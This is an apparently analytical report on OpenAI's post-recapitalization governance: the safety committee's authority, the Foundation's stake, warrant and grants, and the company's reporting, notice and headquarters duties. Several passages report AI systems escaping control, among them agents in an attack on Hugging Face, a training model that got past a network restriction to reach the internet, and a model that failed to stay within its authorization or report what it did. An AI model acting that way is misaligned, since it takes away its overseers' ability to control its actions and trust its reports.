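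The group concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The facts support the conclusion better than the rating. Paragraph 8 requires the certificate to contain a rule about what the PBC's board considers, and the certificate does. Staff seem to have made the decisions in June and July, and the rule does not mention staff. Staff can also make a bad safety decision without thinking about profit, by misreading a warning or trusting their controls too much.

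A state would have a stronger case against the directors if it could show that they knew about the earlier problems and let the tests continue for commercial reasons. Its case might also be stronger if they had no reliable way of learning about such problems, since Delaware law expects directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks. California's lawsuit makes a claim relevant to motive. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Bonta alleges that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

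The incident was also a hard test for the committee, because its power to halt a release was no use against models that did their damage during internal testing. It could have prevented the attack only if it knew about the warning signs and had the authority to stop a test. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence on whether the committee played any part in the decisions before the attack, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures. If staff did not pass the warnings up to the PBC's board, Kolter's right to the board's information would not have helped him.

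The committee's role after the incident is a little clearer, because OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. This is an appropriate job for it, but the committee's own oversight also deserved investigation, and it could not examine that independently. OpenAI also let outsiders look into the incident, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### The later pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

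OpenAI has paused work or withheld a model at least three times since July. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that it paused some model development for two weeks over the summer because of the Hugging Face attack. In September, a pause of 11 days began after a model in training got past a network restriction and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

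OpenAI gave up more in these decisions than in anything Kolter described in May, and they show that it will sacrifice time and sales for safety. It is much less clear who made the decisions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain works for the PBC and was describing the company's own standard. The committee may have insisted on that standard, or agreed with a decision the managers had already made.

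If the managers decided first, this would not count against the committee, because a veto can deter managers from proposing a model they expect the committee to refuse. But the managers would have acted the same way if they had been worried about lawsuits or about customers' reactions after the summer. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart, so they cannot credit the committee with the pauses.

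GPT-6.1 Astra is also a good example of why the committee's authority should not depend on risk thresholds. The Preparedness Framework mostly covers what a model can do. OpenAI held Astra back because of how it behaved, and a capable model that ignores its instructions can be more dangerous than a stronger one that follows them. Paragraph 11 would have allowed the committee to stop Astra for its behavior alone.

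According to the same Chinese report, OpenAI now has a system called "Control Room" that can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. If the committee has authority over training, this system makes that authority easier to use. OpenAI could say whether the committee or its chair can give the instruction.

### Can part-time directors do the job?

The committee's members are part-time directors with other jobs, and they oversee a company with thousands of employees. When the recapitalization closed, Not For Private Gain said it was unrealistic to expect them to do this alone, and that the committee would be a rubber stamp without full-time staff and expert consultants. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to make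 grants.

Bret Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial added to these doubts. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and the Foundation does not need its own laboratory. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, did not mention the Foundation's most important power over the company. That omission supports the critics' fear that the Foundation's directors see it mainly as a charity.

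According to OpenAI, little has changed. The company says in *Our structure* that the committee continues "its current role" of governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. There is a reasonable argument for this view. The people who know the most about the models work for the PBC, and a small separate staff could not repeat their tests. An ordinary company's audit committee also consists of part-time directors who depend on the company's own accountants.

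However, an audit committee has outside auditors who report to it directly, and nobody has shown that the Safety and Security Committee has an equivalent. Without one, the committee learns about risks from the managers whose decisions it reviews. The Hugging Face incident shows why this is a problem even if everyone is honest. Staff wrongly advised that the tests could continue, and a committee that relied on them would probably have made the same mistake. The committee needed someone whose job was to ask why isolated models were communicating in May.

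Two developments since then may help. Christiano gives the committee a second member who can question technical claims, although he is also a part-time director. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations "deep access" to its models and internal systems. METR, for example, will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI linked these agreements to the voluntary White House accord on AI that it signed in September, and it has not made clear whether the assessors will report to the committee. The committee could ask them to do so. It could also ask for staff, because the PBC must supply the people whom the Foundation reasonably needs.

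## What money, staff and technology does the Foundation receive?

The Foundation now owns about 22% of the PBC and can use the PBC's staff, research and AI models free of charge as far as it reasonably needs them. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when the recapitalization closed and would be worth roughly $275 billion at the latest reported valuation. In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the old caps, and outsiders still can't tell whether that was a fair exchange. The Foundation has begun making large grants, but as of September 2026 it had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that it employed anyone to oversee the PBC.

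### The support and services agreement

The safety committee could ask for its own staff because of paragraph 13 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed. It requires a "Support and Services Agreement" between the PBC and the Foundation, under which the PBC must supply the following without payment:

- its advanced research and intellectual property
- its products, including AI models and the tools for building on them
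- the time of its employees
- operational help and support for the Foundation's programs

If the two organizations disagree about what the Foundation needs, the decision of the Foundation's board "shall control". The PBC cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Paragraph 13 does not depend on Class N stock, so as worded the Foundation would keep this support even if it gave up its power to appoint the PBC's directors.

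The main limit is that both the Foundation's requests and the PBC's answers must be reasonable, a word that appears in some form four times in the paragraph. The Foundation could not demand half of the PBC's computing power for a cancer project and expect a court to support it. The other limit is that any access to research and intellectual property must be "designed to preserve the value" of the property. The Foundation could probably use an unreleased model for medical research under a confidentiality agreement, but it could not publish the model for anyone to copy.

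The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same resources in its public summary but omits both limits and the Foundation's right to settle disagreements. The summary therefore makes the Foundation's access sound broader, and its position in a dispute weaker, than California's text does.

OpenAI has not published the agreement, and paragraph 13 does not entitle California to a copy, so the state may have to ask.

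### If the PBC refuses a request

Suppose the Foundation asks for six engineers to spend a year checking the PBC's safety testing and reporting to the committee. The PBC's managers refuse because they need those engineers for a product launch.

The Foundation would have a strong case, because paragraph 13 names employees among the resources it can request and overseeing safety is part of its work. The managers could argue that a year is too long, or that the PBC's own safety staff already answer the committee's questions. If the Foundation's board then voted that the Foundation reasonably needed the engineers, the PBC would have to provide them or break its contract. The PBC could still claim in court that the board had acted unreasonably, but that would be hard to show when the request is for six people from a company of thousands. The protection for intellectual property would not help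 the PBC much either, since its own engineers already work with its secrets.

A well-argued request could still fail. Paragraph 13 gives the decision to the full board of eleven, so the request needs six votes. Even if all five members of the safety committee vote for it, it needs the vote of one of the other six directors, all of whom sit on the PBC's board. Altman is one of those six, and paragraph 13 does not stop him from voting on whether his own managers' refusal stands.

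The engineers would also remain employees of the company whose work they were checking. Unless the agreement protects them, their managers could hold a critical report against them when deciding on pay or promotion. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own engineers and using paragraph 13 only for access to models and test results.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, because little is known about what the PBC has supplied and the Foundation appears short of staff. The concern is reasonable, but the PBC owes only what the Foundation reasonably requires, and there is no public sign that the Foundation has asked for oversight staff and been refused. If it never asked, the fault lies with its directors, who have a duty to further the mission. Not For Private Gain wants the PBC to publish specific figures for its support, which would at least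 show whether the Foundation is using the agreement.

### The stake and the warrant

The Foundation's tax filing shows that it held about $140.2 billion in PBC shares and about $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University. It had started 2025 with about $14 million.

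The company's valuation has risen since. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian news article from December 2026, reports that OpenAI is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier hoping for $1.4 trillion.

| Date | Foundation's shares in the PBC | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (closing) | 26% | $130 billion |
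| December 2025 (tax filing) | Not stated | $140 billion |
| March 2026 (estimate) | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| December 2026 (estimate, if the new round closes) | 22% | $275 billion |

These figures leave out the warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above the target when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

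OpenAI has not published the warrant's formula, but warrants often work as follows. Suppose the shares cost $1 at closing and the warrant covers 100 shares at $10 each. If the price in 2040 is $10 or less, the Foundation gets nothing. At $20, the Foundation gains $10 on each of the 100 shares, or $1,000, which the PBC pays with 50 new shares. At $50, the gain is $4,000, which the PBC pays with 80 new shares.

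The target depends on the share price, and selling new shares can raise a company's valuation without raising that price. A valuation of $5 trillion, ten times the figure at closing, would therefore not be enough. In March 2026, investors valued the PBC at about $730 billion before adding their own money, so the share price was about 1.5 times its level at closing. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the share price would be slightly more than double its level at closing and would still have to rise nearly fivefold by 2040.

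OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so investors cannot estimate how much it would dilute their stakes, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). The best public clue to the warrant's value is the $26.8 billion estimate in the tax filing, though the warrant may turn out to be worth nothing. The rights listed in the filing are almost certainly the warrant, and IT之家 describes them that way.

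### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old structure, the nonprofit owned about 2% of the for-profit company, according to a 2023 press report cited by Not For Private Gain. The nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. That right would have paid nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, but then it could have paid more than everyone else's shares combined.

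The table compares the two arrangements as if the company's whole value were paid out, and it leaves out the warrant and later share sales. OpenAI has not disclosed the total of the caps, so the table uses two hypothetical totals.

| Value of the company | Old claim, caps total $1 trillion | Old claim, caps total $4 trillion | New claim, 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
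| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $6.08 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit is worse off once the company is worth more than about $1.3 trillion if the caps were $1 trillion, or about $5.3 trillion if they were $4 trillion. The warrant would narrow the gap in the last row by an unknown amount. A person's view of the exchange should therefore depend mostly on how high the caps were and how likely AGI is to make OpenAI worth many trillions of dollars.

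### Was the exchange fair?

The harshest critic is the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. His *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues that the nonprofit previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. In his view, as Transformer reported, a deal at fair market value would have left it with more than half of the shares. This is plausible if the caps were low compared with what investors expected OpenAI to earn, but he could not see the caps either.

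Weissman suggested a different test in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written in September 2025, when OpenAI proposed a stake of $100 billion. He argued that the payment should at least equal the difference between the company's $500 billion valuation and its value if the caps had stayed. This is a sensible way to measure what investors gained, but nobody can observe the second value, and some of the increase came from OpenAI's growing business. Public Citizen thought the choice of recipient mattered even more, and wanted the payment to go to independent charities because it considered the nonprofit subordinate to the company.

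*Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, published by Transformer before the deal, reports that the experts it consulted disagreed about whether the law required a separate payment to the nonprofit for loosening its control. It also reports that the October 2024 investors could demand their $6.6 billion back with 9% interest if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years, which suggests they placed a high value on loosening that control. The case for a separate payment became weaker when the Foundation kept the power to appoint the board, though it gave up its direct authority over the business.

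OpenAI responds that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. It also says the shares and the warrant together position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". Microsoft held slightly more shares at closing, so that claim depends on the warrant paying out or Microsoft's stake shrinking. The board's vote is weak evidence of a fair price because almost all the directors who voted were also going to govern the PBC.

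Taylor makes a better point when he says the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Profits above the caps would have come only after OpenAI had succeeded on a huge scale, perhaps too late to help society prepare for AGI. A charity might reasonably prefer a smaller amount now, especially if it thinks such success is unlikely.

The stake also grew during the negotiations. In January 2025, press reports put it at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates was between 9% and 19% of the company. The final 26% is clearly better, but Not For Private Gain still considers the deal a loss for the public unless the shares and the warrant match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, which it thinks is unlikely.

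The attorneys general had more information than these critics, but they did not publish their analysis. Bonta's phrase "fair or reasonable" sets a looser standard than "fair", the term investment banks normally use in formal opinions on a price. He also presents fairness as something he relied on when agreeing not to object, rather than as his own finding. In paragraph 28, he says he relied "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and representations.

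Delaware's review is stronger evidence because Jennings had her own adviser, Moelis, and she probably would not have approved a price that Moelis considered clearly unfair. However, her announcement does not report what Moelis concluded, so the public can't see what Moelis assumed about the caps or the chance of extreme success.

### Does the warrant reward speed?

Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed, on the assumption that the share price must rise tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI's description suggests that the target applies to the price when the warrant expires, so reaching it early would bring no extra benefit. If so, the Foundation could gain more from a company that delayed a model and kept its value than from one that grew quickly and then had a disaster.

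The warrant's incentive to take risks is a greater concern. Suppose that in 2039 the share price is eight times its level at closing. The warrant would then pay nothing, and someone who owned only the warrant would have little to lose from a dangerous release that might double the price. The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, so it would have a great deal to lose. The old right to profits above the caps already had the same flaw. The directors do not gain personally from the warrant, because the money goes to a charity.

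OpenAI's page on its structure presents the link between the Foundation's resources and the PBC's growth as an advantage, and does not address the concern about speed.

### Grants and staff since the closing

The Foundation promised $25 billion for health and for "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce AI's risks and spread its benefits, but set no deadline. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家. The website Mentat reports that $250 million of the planned giving is for research on sharing the economic gains from AI.

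At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to meet its commitment. That annual amount is about 0.5% of the nearly $200 billion its stake was worth in September. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that this rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity. The Foundation has practical reasons to start slowly, since its shares don't yet trade publicly and new grantmakers need time to find good projects, but these reasons are less convincing when its leaders expect AGI soon.

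Some of the money may also help the PBC. The Foundation was a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid their contributions from their businesses, according to Not For Private Gain. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to support the Foundation for free, but the memorandum has no specific rule against the Foundation paying for things the PBC would otherwise have bought. Only the directors' general duties and the conflict-of-interest policies limit such spending.

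The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the closing. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, leads its work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science grantmaker, leads life sciences. Not For Private Gain considers both promising choices, but their job is to make grants, not to help the board supervise the company.

Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to hire a chief executive who is independent of the PBC and knows enough about AI safety to oversee it. The Foundation has enough money to hire technical staff. Twenty engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the grants it approved in eight months.

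## What must OpenAI report, and when must it give notice?

OpenAI's PBC must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Its senior staff and members of one Foundation committee must be available to meet the Delaware and California attorneys general during the year. The Foundation must also give the attorneys general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to certain changes at the PBC. This gives the states time and information, but an attorney general who wants to stop a change still has to go to court. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of the first yearly report.

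### The yearly public report

Paragraph 17 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the PBC to provide "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The Delaware statement has a matching term, according to Not For Private Gain, although the Delaware Department of Justice left both the report and the meetings out of its public list of commitments.

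"Fully public" means that the PBC can't satisfy the term with a confidential report to regulators or a short summary of a longer private document. "Demonstrate" seems to require evidence as well as description. Paragraph 17 sets no due date, doesn't list what the report must contain, and doesn't require an outside auditor or the Foundation's approval.

Nobody can yet measure whether AGI has benefited humanity, so the PBC has to choose something else to measure, which makes it easy to write a weak report. For example, it could count ChatGPT's users and call the increase progress. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain pointed to a recent OpenAI policy submission that a reader might take to mean that useful AI tools were the main way to advance the mission. The group observed that this description would fit any AI company.

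The Charter's four principles would be a better structure for the report. With a chapter on each, the report would have to cover long-term safety and cooperation with other developers, which user numbers don't measure. Not For Private Gain calls for the attorneys general to judge OpenAI's compliance by the same principles.

### Delaware's rule for public benefit corporations

The PBC would owe a report even without paragraph 17. Lawyers generally read section 366 of Delaware's General Corporation Law as requiring a statement to shareholders at least once every two years. The company has to publish the statement, or issue it more often, only if its certificate or bylaws require that. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes the report as an annual benefit report to shareholders and the public, which fits the laws of many other states but probably not Delaware's.

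On that reading, paragraph 17 doubles the reporting frequency and makes the report available to people who own no shares. It also makes the first report due earlier, since the statutory statement would not be due until about October 2027.

Section 366 is stricter about contents, however. The statement must state the objectives the board chose for promoting the public benefit, the standards it adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded. The PBC must comply with both rules, so it would be sensible to publish one document a year that contains everything the statute requires.

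Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has already published something similar. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* divides the company's purpose into five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits, and assesses the company against each. Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, and the foreword starts with successes, such as the 33,000 serious software flaws that security teams found with Anthropic's model.

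The last chapter is a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The Foundation could similarly add a commentary to the PBC's report, but it would carry less weight because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also govern the PBC.

### Is the first report late?

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had published no report, and expected one soon because the deal had closed in late October 2025. Whether OpenAI has now missed a deadline depends on the meaning of "at least annually":

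- If a report must appear within every twelve months after the closing, the first was due by October 28, 2026.
- If the PBC owes one report in each calendar year, it has until December 31, 2026.
- If it owes a report on each year of operation, it can take some time after the year ends to write it, as listed companies do.

The text favors OpenAI for a while because it sets no firm deadline for the first report. The two sides wrote firm deadlines when they wanted them, such as the one-year limit for OpenAI to have a second Foundation-only director. But this argument gets weaker every month, and a first report in the spring of 2027 would be hard to describe as annual.

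OpenAI also has practical reasons to write a dry and accurate report. Securities law restricts promotional statements by a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report on the company's achievements can come close to promotion. California is suing over the Hugging Face incident and could use whatever OpenAI writes about it as evidence. Neither reason excuses the PBC from publishing a report, and OpenAI knew about that duty long before the lawsuit.

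### The eight topics that critics want covered

Not For Private Gain's September review lists eight topics for the first report. There is no report to check against the list, so the table shows what the public could learn from other sources by December 2026.

| Topic | What the group wants to know | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of "safety and security" | The contract language that defines the committee's approval right | Nothing |
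| Use of the committee's authority | When it required safeguards or delays, its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it reviewed the Pentagon contract | Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays |
| Resources for the committee | Figures for money, staff and access to technology | Nothing |
| News of incidents | How the committee learned of earlier security failures, and what it did | Only that it would oversee the investigation of the attack |
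| Directors' two duties | Conflicts that arose, how directors resolved them, and whether the Foundation has its own lawyers | The requirement of yearly training |
| The promise to stop competing | Whether OpenAI stands by it and how it has prepared | The Charter, still online |
| The share offering | Whether the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive it | Nothing definite |
| Directors' independence | Who counts as independent, by what standard, and who sits on the three independent committees | An older list of independent directors, without the standard |

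OpenAI could leave out most of these topics and still comply with paragraph 17, which concerns progress toward the mission. Seven of the eight concern how the Foundation's and the PBC's directors do their jobs. Not For Private Gain does not claim that the text requires them. It argues that a report on the mission should describe the Foundation's oversight, because that oversight is perhaps the most important means of keeping the PBC to its mission.

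This argument is persuasive for safety decisions, where directors are supposed to consider only the mission. Readers can't tell whether the PBC has put the mission first unless they know what the committee asked for and what it got. The argument is weaker for directors' independence, which OpenAI could explain just as well on its website or in a prospectus.

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to write the report, but the committee's decisions and the directors' conflicts are largely the Foundation's business, and the memorandum does not require the Foundation to publish anything about them. The PBC could fairly say that it can't speak for a committee that supervises it. A joint report would solve this, and the memorandum doesn't prevent one.

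Not For Private Gain expects the Foundation's grants to be prominent in the report, because OpenAI has been more willing to discuss them than the rest of the Foundation's work. It wants the report to show that the spending is fast enough and well aimed, and warns that grants alone do not fulfill the Foundation's purpose. The report would also be a good place to explain accurately who now decides on safety. As of September, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still described the company as it was before the recapitalization, and did not mention that there are now two organizations or that the committee can halt a release.

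### The meetings

Paragraph 18 lets California get information more privately, through regular meetings. Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. Senior members of the PBC must be available every quarter, "and more frequently as needed". Before each meeting, OpenAI must help set an agenda and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". Delaware has a similar term, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter report from the day of the closing, gives the same schedule for both offices.

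"Available" means the state must request a meeting, so OpenAI has not broken the term if the office never asks. The office also chooses whom to press for details, since "senior members" could mean the chief executive or a department head.

The state may get a narrow view of the Foundation, because paragraph 18 names the Mission & Strategy Committee but not the Safety and Security Committee. Unless Kolter or Paul Christiano attends, the office will hear the Foundation's side only from people who also govern the company. The office could ask for Kolter to attend, but paragraph 18 does not entitle it to his attendance.

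Quarterly meetings are also too infrequent to catch a fast-moving problem. If the PBC's meetings had taken place every three months after the closing, one would have fallen in late April 2026 and the next in late July. The whole Hugging Face episode happened between them. OpenAI's agents began using an improvised message board on May 12, and on July 21 OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The state could have asked for an extra meeting, but only if it had known there was a reason to, and paragraphs 17 to 19 don't require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about a safety incident when it happens.

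Not For Private Gain presumes that the meetings take place, and notes that nothing about their timing or content is public. Both states have since used stronger tools. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident before filing its lawsuit, and Delaware served its subpoena in November. This doesn't prove that the meetings failed, because a state preparing for court needs documents and sworn answers, which a meeting with an agreed agenda does not produce.

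### Which events require notice

The memorandum requires 21 days' written notice for four events, all in paragraph 19. Two other paragraphs set looser notice duties about the Safety and Security Committee.

| Event | Paragraph | When California must hear of it | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of control of the PBC | 19(a) | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | Same |
| A change to the PBC's mission in its certificate | 19(b) | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | Same |
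| An amendment to the PBC's certificate that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of Class N stock | 19(c) | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | Same |
| A move of either headquarters out of California | 19(d) | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | No notice |
| A material change to the committee's authority | 11 | In advance, with no minimum period | Unclear |
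| The committee's contract with the PBC, and any material amendment | 9 | "Promptly", which may mean afterwards | Unclear |

The Delaware column depends on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents, which lists the same 21-day period for Delaware. Jennings's announcement omits that figure, but Obsolete also reported that both offices would get 21 days.

The announcement's promise of notice before "significant changes in corporate governance" would naturally cover a new rule on how to dismiss the chief executive. Such a rule is not one of the three events in the Delaware statement, so OpenAI could adopt it without telling Jennings first.

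California's list has similar gaps. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, but the state gets notice of only some of them:

- **Material assets.** The PBC needs approval to sell ChatGPT to another company. The sale would leave the same people in control of the PBC, so it would probably not require notice.
- **Bylaws.** The PBC needs approval for a bylaw that disproportionately harms the Foundation as the Class N holder. The notice duty covers amendments to the certificate and does not mention bylaws.
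- **Governance guidelines.** The PBC needs approval for any change to them, however small, and the state gets no notice of even a large one.

The bylaws are the most serious of these. The PBC's bylaws require two-thirds of the nonemployee directors to agree before the chief executive can be fired, which shows how much power a company can shift without amending its certificate. A bylaw can't override the certificate, so the Foundation's basic right to appoint directors is safe. Details such as how the Foundation must call a vote, or how long a removal takes, may be less secure.

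Paragraph 19 also ties the notice to the Foundation's consent. This works well for a sale of the company, because the PBC needs the Foundation's approval before it signs a binding agreement, so the state would learn of the sale while the terms were still open. But it works badly when the Foundation has nothing to approve. Moving the PBC's headquarters is not among the six decisions, so it is unclear what consent would trigger that notice. A surrender of the Class N stock may not be covered by the list at all.

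As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no event that had required a notice. The share offering could easily require the first one if OpenAI rewrites its certificate before listing.

### How to count the 21 days

Under paragraph 20, a notice counts as filed when the attorney general's office receives it during normal business hours. One that arrives after 5:00 p.m., or on a day when the office is closed, counts as filed on the next business day. The notice must include all the material facts the attorney general needs to evaluate it fully. If any are missing, the notice is incomplete and does not count as filed.

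Suppose the Foundation wants to approve a new mission for the PBC and sends its notice in December 2026.

| What happens | The notice counts as filed | Earliest date the Foundation can consent |
|---|---|---|
| A complete notice arrives on Friday, December 4, at 4:30 p.m. | Friday, December 4 | Friday, December 25 |
| A complete notice arrives on Friday, December 4, at 5:30 p.m. | Monday, December 7 | Monday, December 28 |
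| An incomplete notice arrives on December 4, and the missing facts follow at noon on Monday, December 21 | Monday, December 21 | Monday, January 11, 2027 |

The period is counted in calendar days, so holidays leave the office fewer working days. In the second row, it would have only 14 between December 7 and December 28.

The rule on incomplete notices protects the state better than the length of the 21-day notice period does, because the period does not start until OpenAI has disclosed the material facts. The attorney general may also ask for further information and must receive it promptly, but a request does not itself stop the period from running. The state would have to argue that the original notice lacked a material fact, and the memorandum does not specify who decides that. In practice, the attorney general's office would tell the Foundation that the notice was incomplete, and the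 Foundation would have to wait or risk a court agreeing with the state.

### Who pays for the state's experts

The attorney general has sole discretion to hire experts or consultants to help review any transaction that requires the 21-day notice. The Foundation must cover the actual, reasonable and direct costs of the review, including administrative costs, by paying the state's invoices or reimbursing the state. There is no fixed ceiling, but the total can't exceed what is reasonable and necessary for the review, and the attorney general must try not to duplicate work unnecessarily.

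Not For Private Gain describes this as review "at OpenAI's expense", which is slightly misleading because the Foundation, a charity, pays rather than the company that wants the change. The amounts are small for the Foundation, though, since a $2 million bill from an investment bank would equal 0.2% of the grants it approved in eight months.

The phrase "to have under contract" in paragraph 20 suggests that California can hire its experts before any notice arrives. That would be wise, since finding a bank or technical adviser without conflicts of interest could take much of the 21 days. But the Foundation owes only the costs of reviewing a transaction on the 21-day list. Paragraph 20 would not make it pay for an AI specialist to study the yearly report or an amendment to the safety committee's contract.

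### Why notice is not a veto

The PBC can't go ahead if the Foundation refuses one of the six approvals, but an attorney general's objection alone doesn't stop it. In the second example above, California could use the time until December 28 to ask questions, tell the Foundation's directors that approving the new mission would breach their duties, or negotiate different wording. If the directors still intended to approve it, the state would have to ask a court to stop them. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

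Paragraph 19 gives the attorney general nothing to approve or reject. The Foundation must reimburse the costs of "making the determination", which might suggest that the office has the power to issue a ruling, but the phrase probably means only its decision about whether to act.

The attorney general's silence during the 21 days does not count as approval. In paragraph 28 the attorney general reserves all rights, so California could still sue later, but it would then be trying to undo a change that investors and new directors were already relying on.

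Three weeks is much shorter than the original review, which took Jennings 384 days with help from outside lawyers and a bank. The offices now know the company much better, and a mission amendment takes less time to study than a whole restructuring. But a sale of the PBC could be as complicated as the recapitalization, and the offices would still get three weeks' notice.

The notice could still be effective without a lawsuit, because a firm letter in the first week might be enough to change the plan. Both offices won their concessions in 2025 by negotiating with a company that wanted a quick decision. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and a company about to sell shares publicly would not want a state to sue over who controls it.

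That depends on who holds the two offices. Both attorneys general are elected, and Obsolete suggested that the recapitalization decision was ultimately more political than legal. Public pressure mattered then because the plan had been public for months, which gave coalitions time to organize against it. A notice under paragraph 19 goes only to the attorneys general, and nothing requires them or the Foundation to publish it. Not For Private Gain has asked the Foundation to publish any written approval it gives for the share offering, but the public would see that document only after the Foundation had decided.

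## What must OpenAI keep in California?

OpenAI must keep the headquarters of both the Foundation and the PBC in California, subject to the mission and the directors' duties under Delaware law. The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed does not specify a number of jobs or offices, or expressly require the Foundation's assets to stay in the state. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a move of either headquarters, although it is unclear whether the PBC needs that consent. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that either organization planned to leave.

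### The headquarters commitment

Under paragraph 1 of the memorandum, OpenAI "will maintain its NFP headquarters and have its PBC headquarters in California". The promise has no end date, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. But the promise is "subject to" the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties.

The exception could be narrow or very wide. Merger agreements often contain a similar one, called a fiduciary out, which lets a board abandon a promise if keeping it would breach the directors' duties. If paragraph 1 works the same way, OpenAI can almost never use the exception, because directors who keep a company in San Francisco for ordinary business reasons are not breaching any duty.

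OpenAI could argue instead that directors exercise their fiduciary duties whenever they decide in good faith that a move would be better. The PBC's directors may consider shareholders' interests on ordinary business questions, so under that reading lower taxes might justify a move. The Foundation's directors would need a reason connected to the mission, such as being able to hire better safety experts elsewhere.

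The narrow reading seems more likely to be correct, because directors already have to act in good faith and the promise would add almost nothing under OpenAI's reading. But the drafters left out the details that usually make a fiduciary out narrow, such as a requirement that lawyers first advise the board that it has no other choice.

Bonta did not mention the exception in his public statement. The California Department of Justice announced that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". This fairly summarizes the main promise, but paragraph 1 covers only the two headquarters, so the PBC could move most of its engineers to Seattle and still comply.

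The memorandum does not define "headquarters" either. To decide which lawsuits they can hear, US federal courts look for the place where a company's senior officers direct its activities. If a California court used the same test, a San Francisco address would not be enough once OpenAI's senior officers were directing it from another state.

### Jobs, offices and tax revenue

The memorandum begins with nine recitals, introductory statements that explain the agreement's background. Six concern what OpenAI and California do for each other. In the most specific one, the PBC "will continue to increase its hiring of employees in the state", expand its offices there and generate "material" tax revenue.

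None of this has a target or a deadline. The only economic figure describes OpenAI's current contribution to California, which is thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion of "positive economic impact" each year. The recitals come before the words "It is therefore agreed," and courts generally use recitals to interpret unclear terms rather than treat them as promises.

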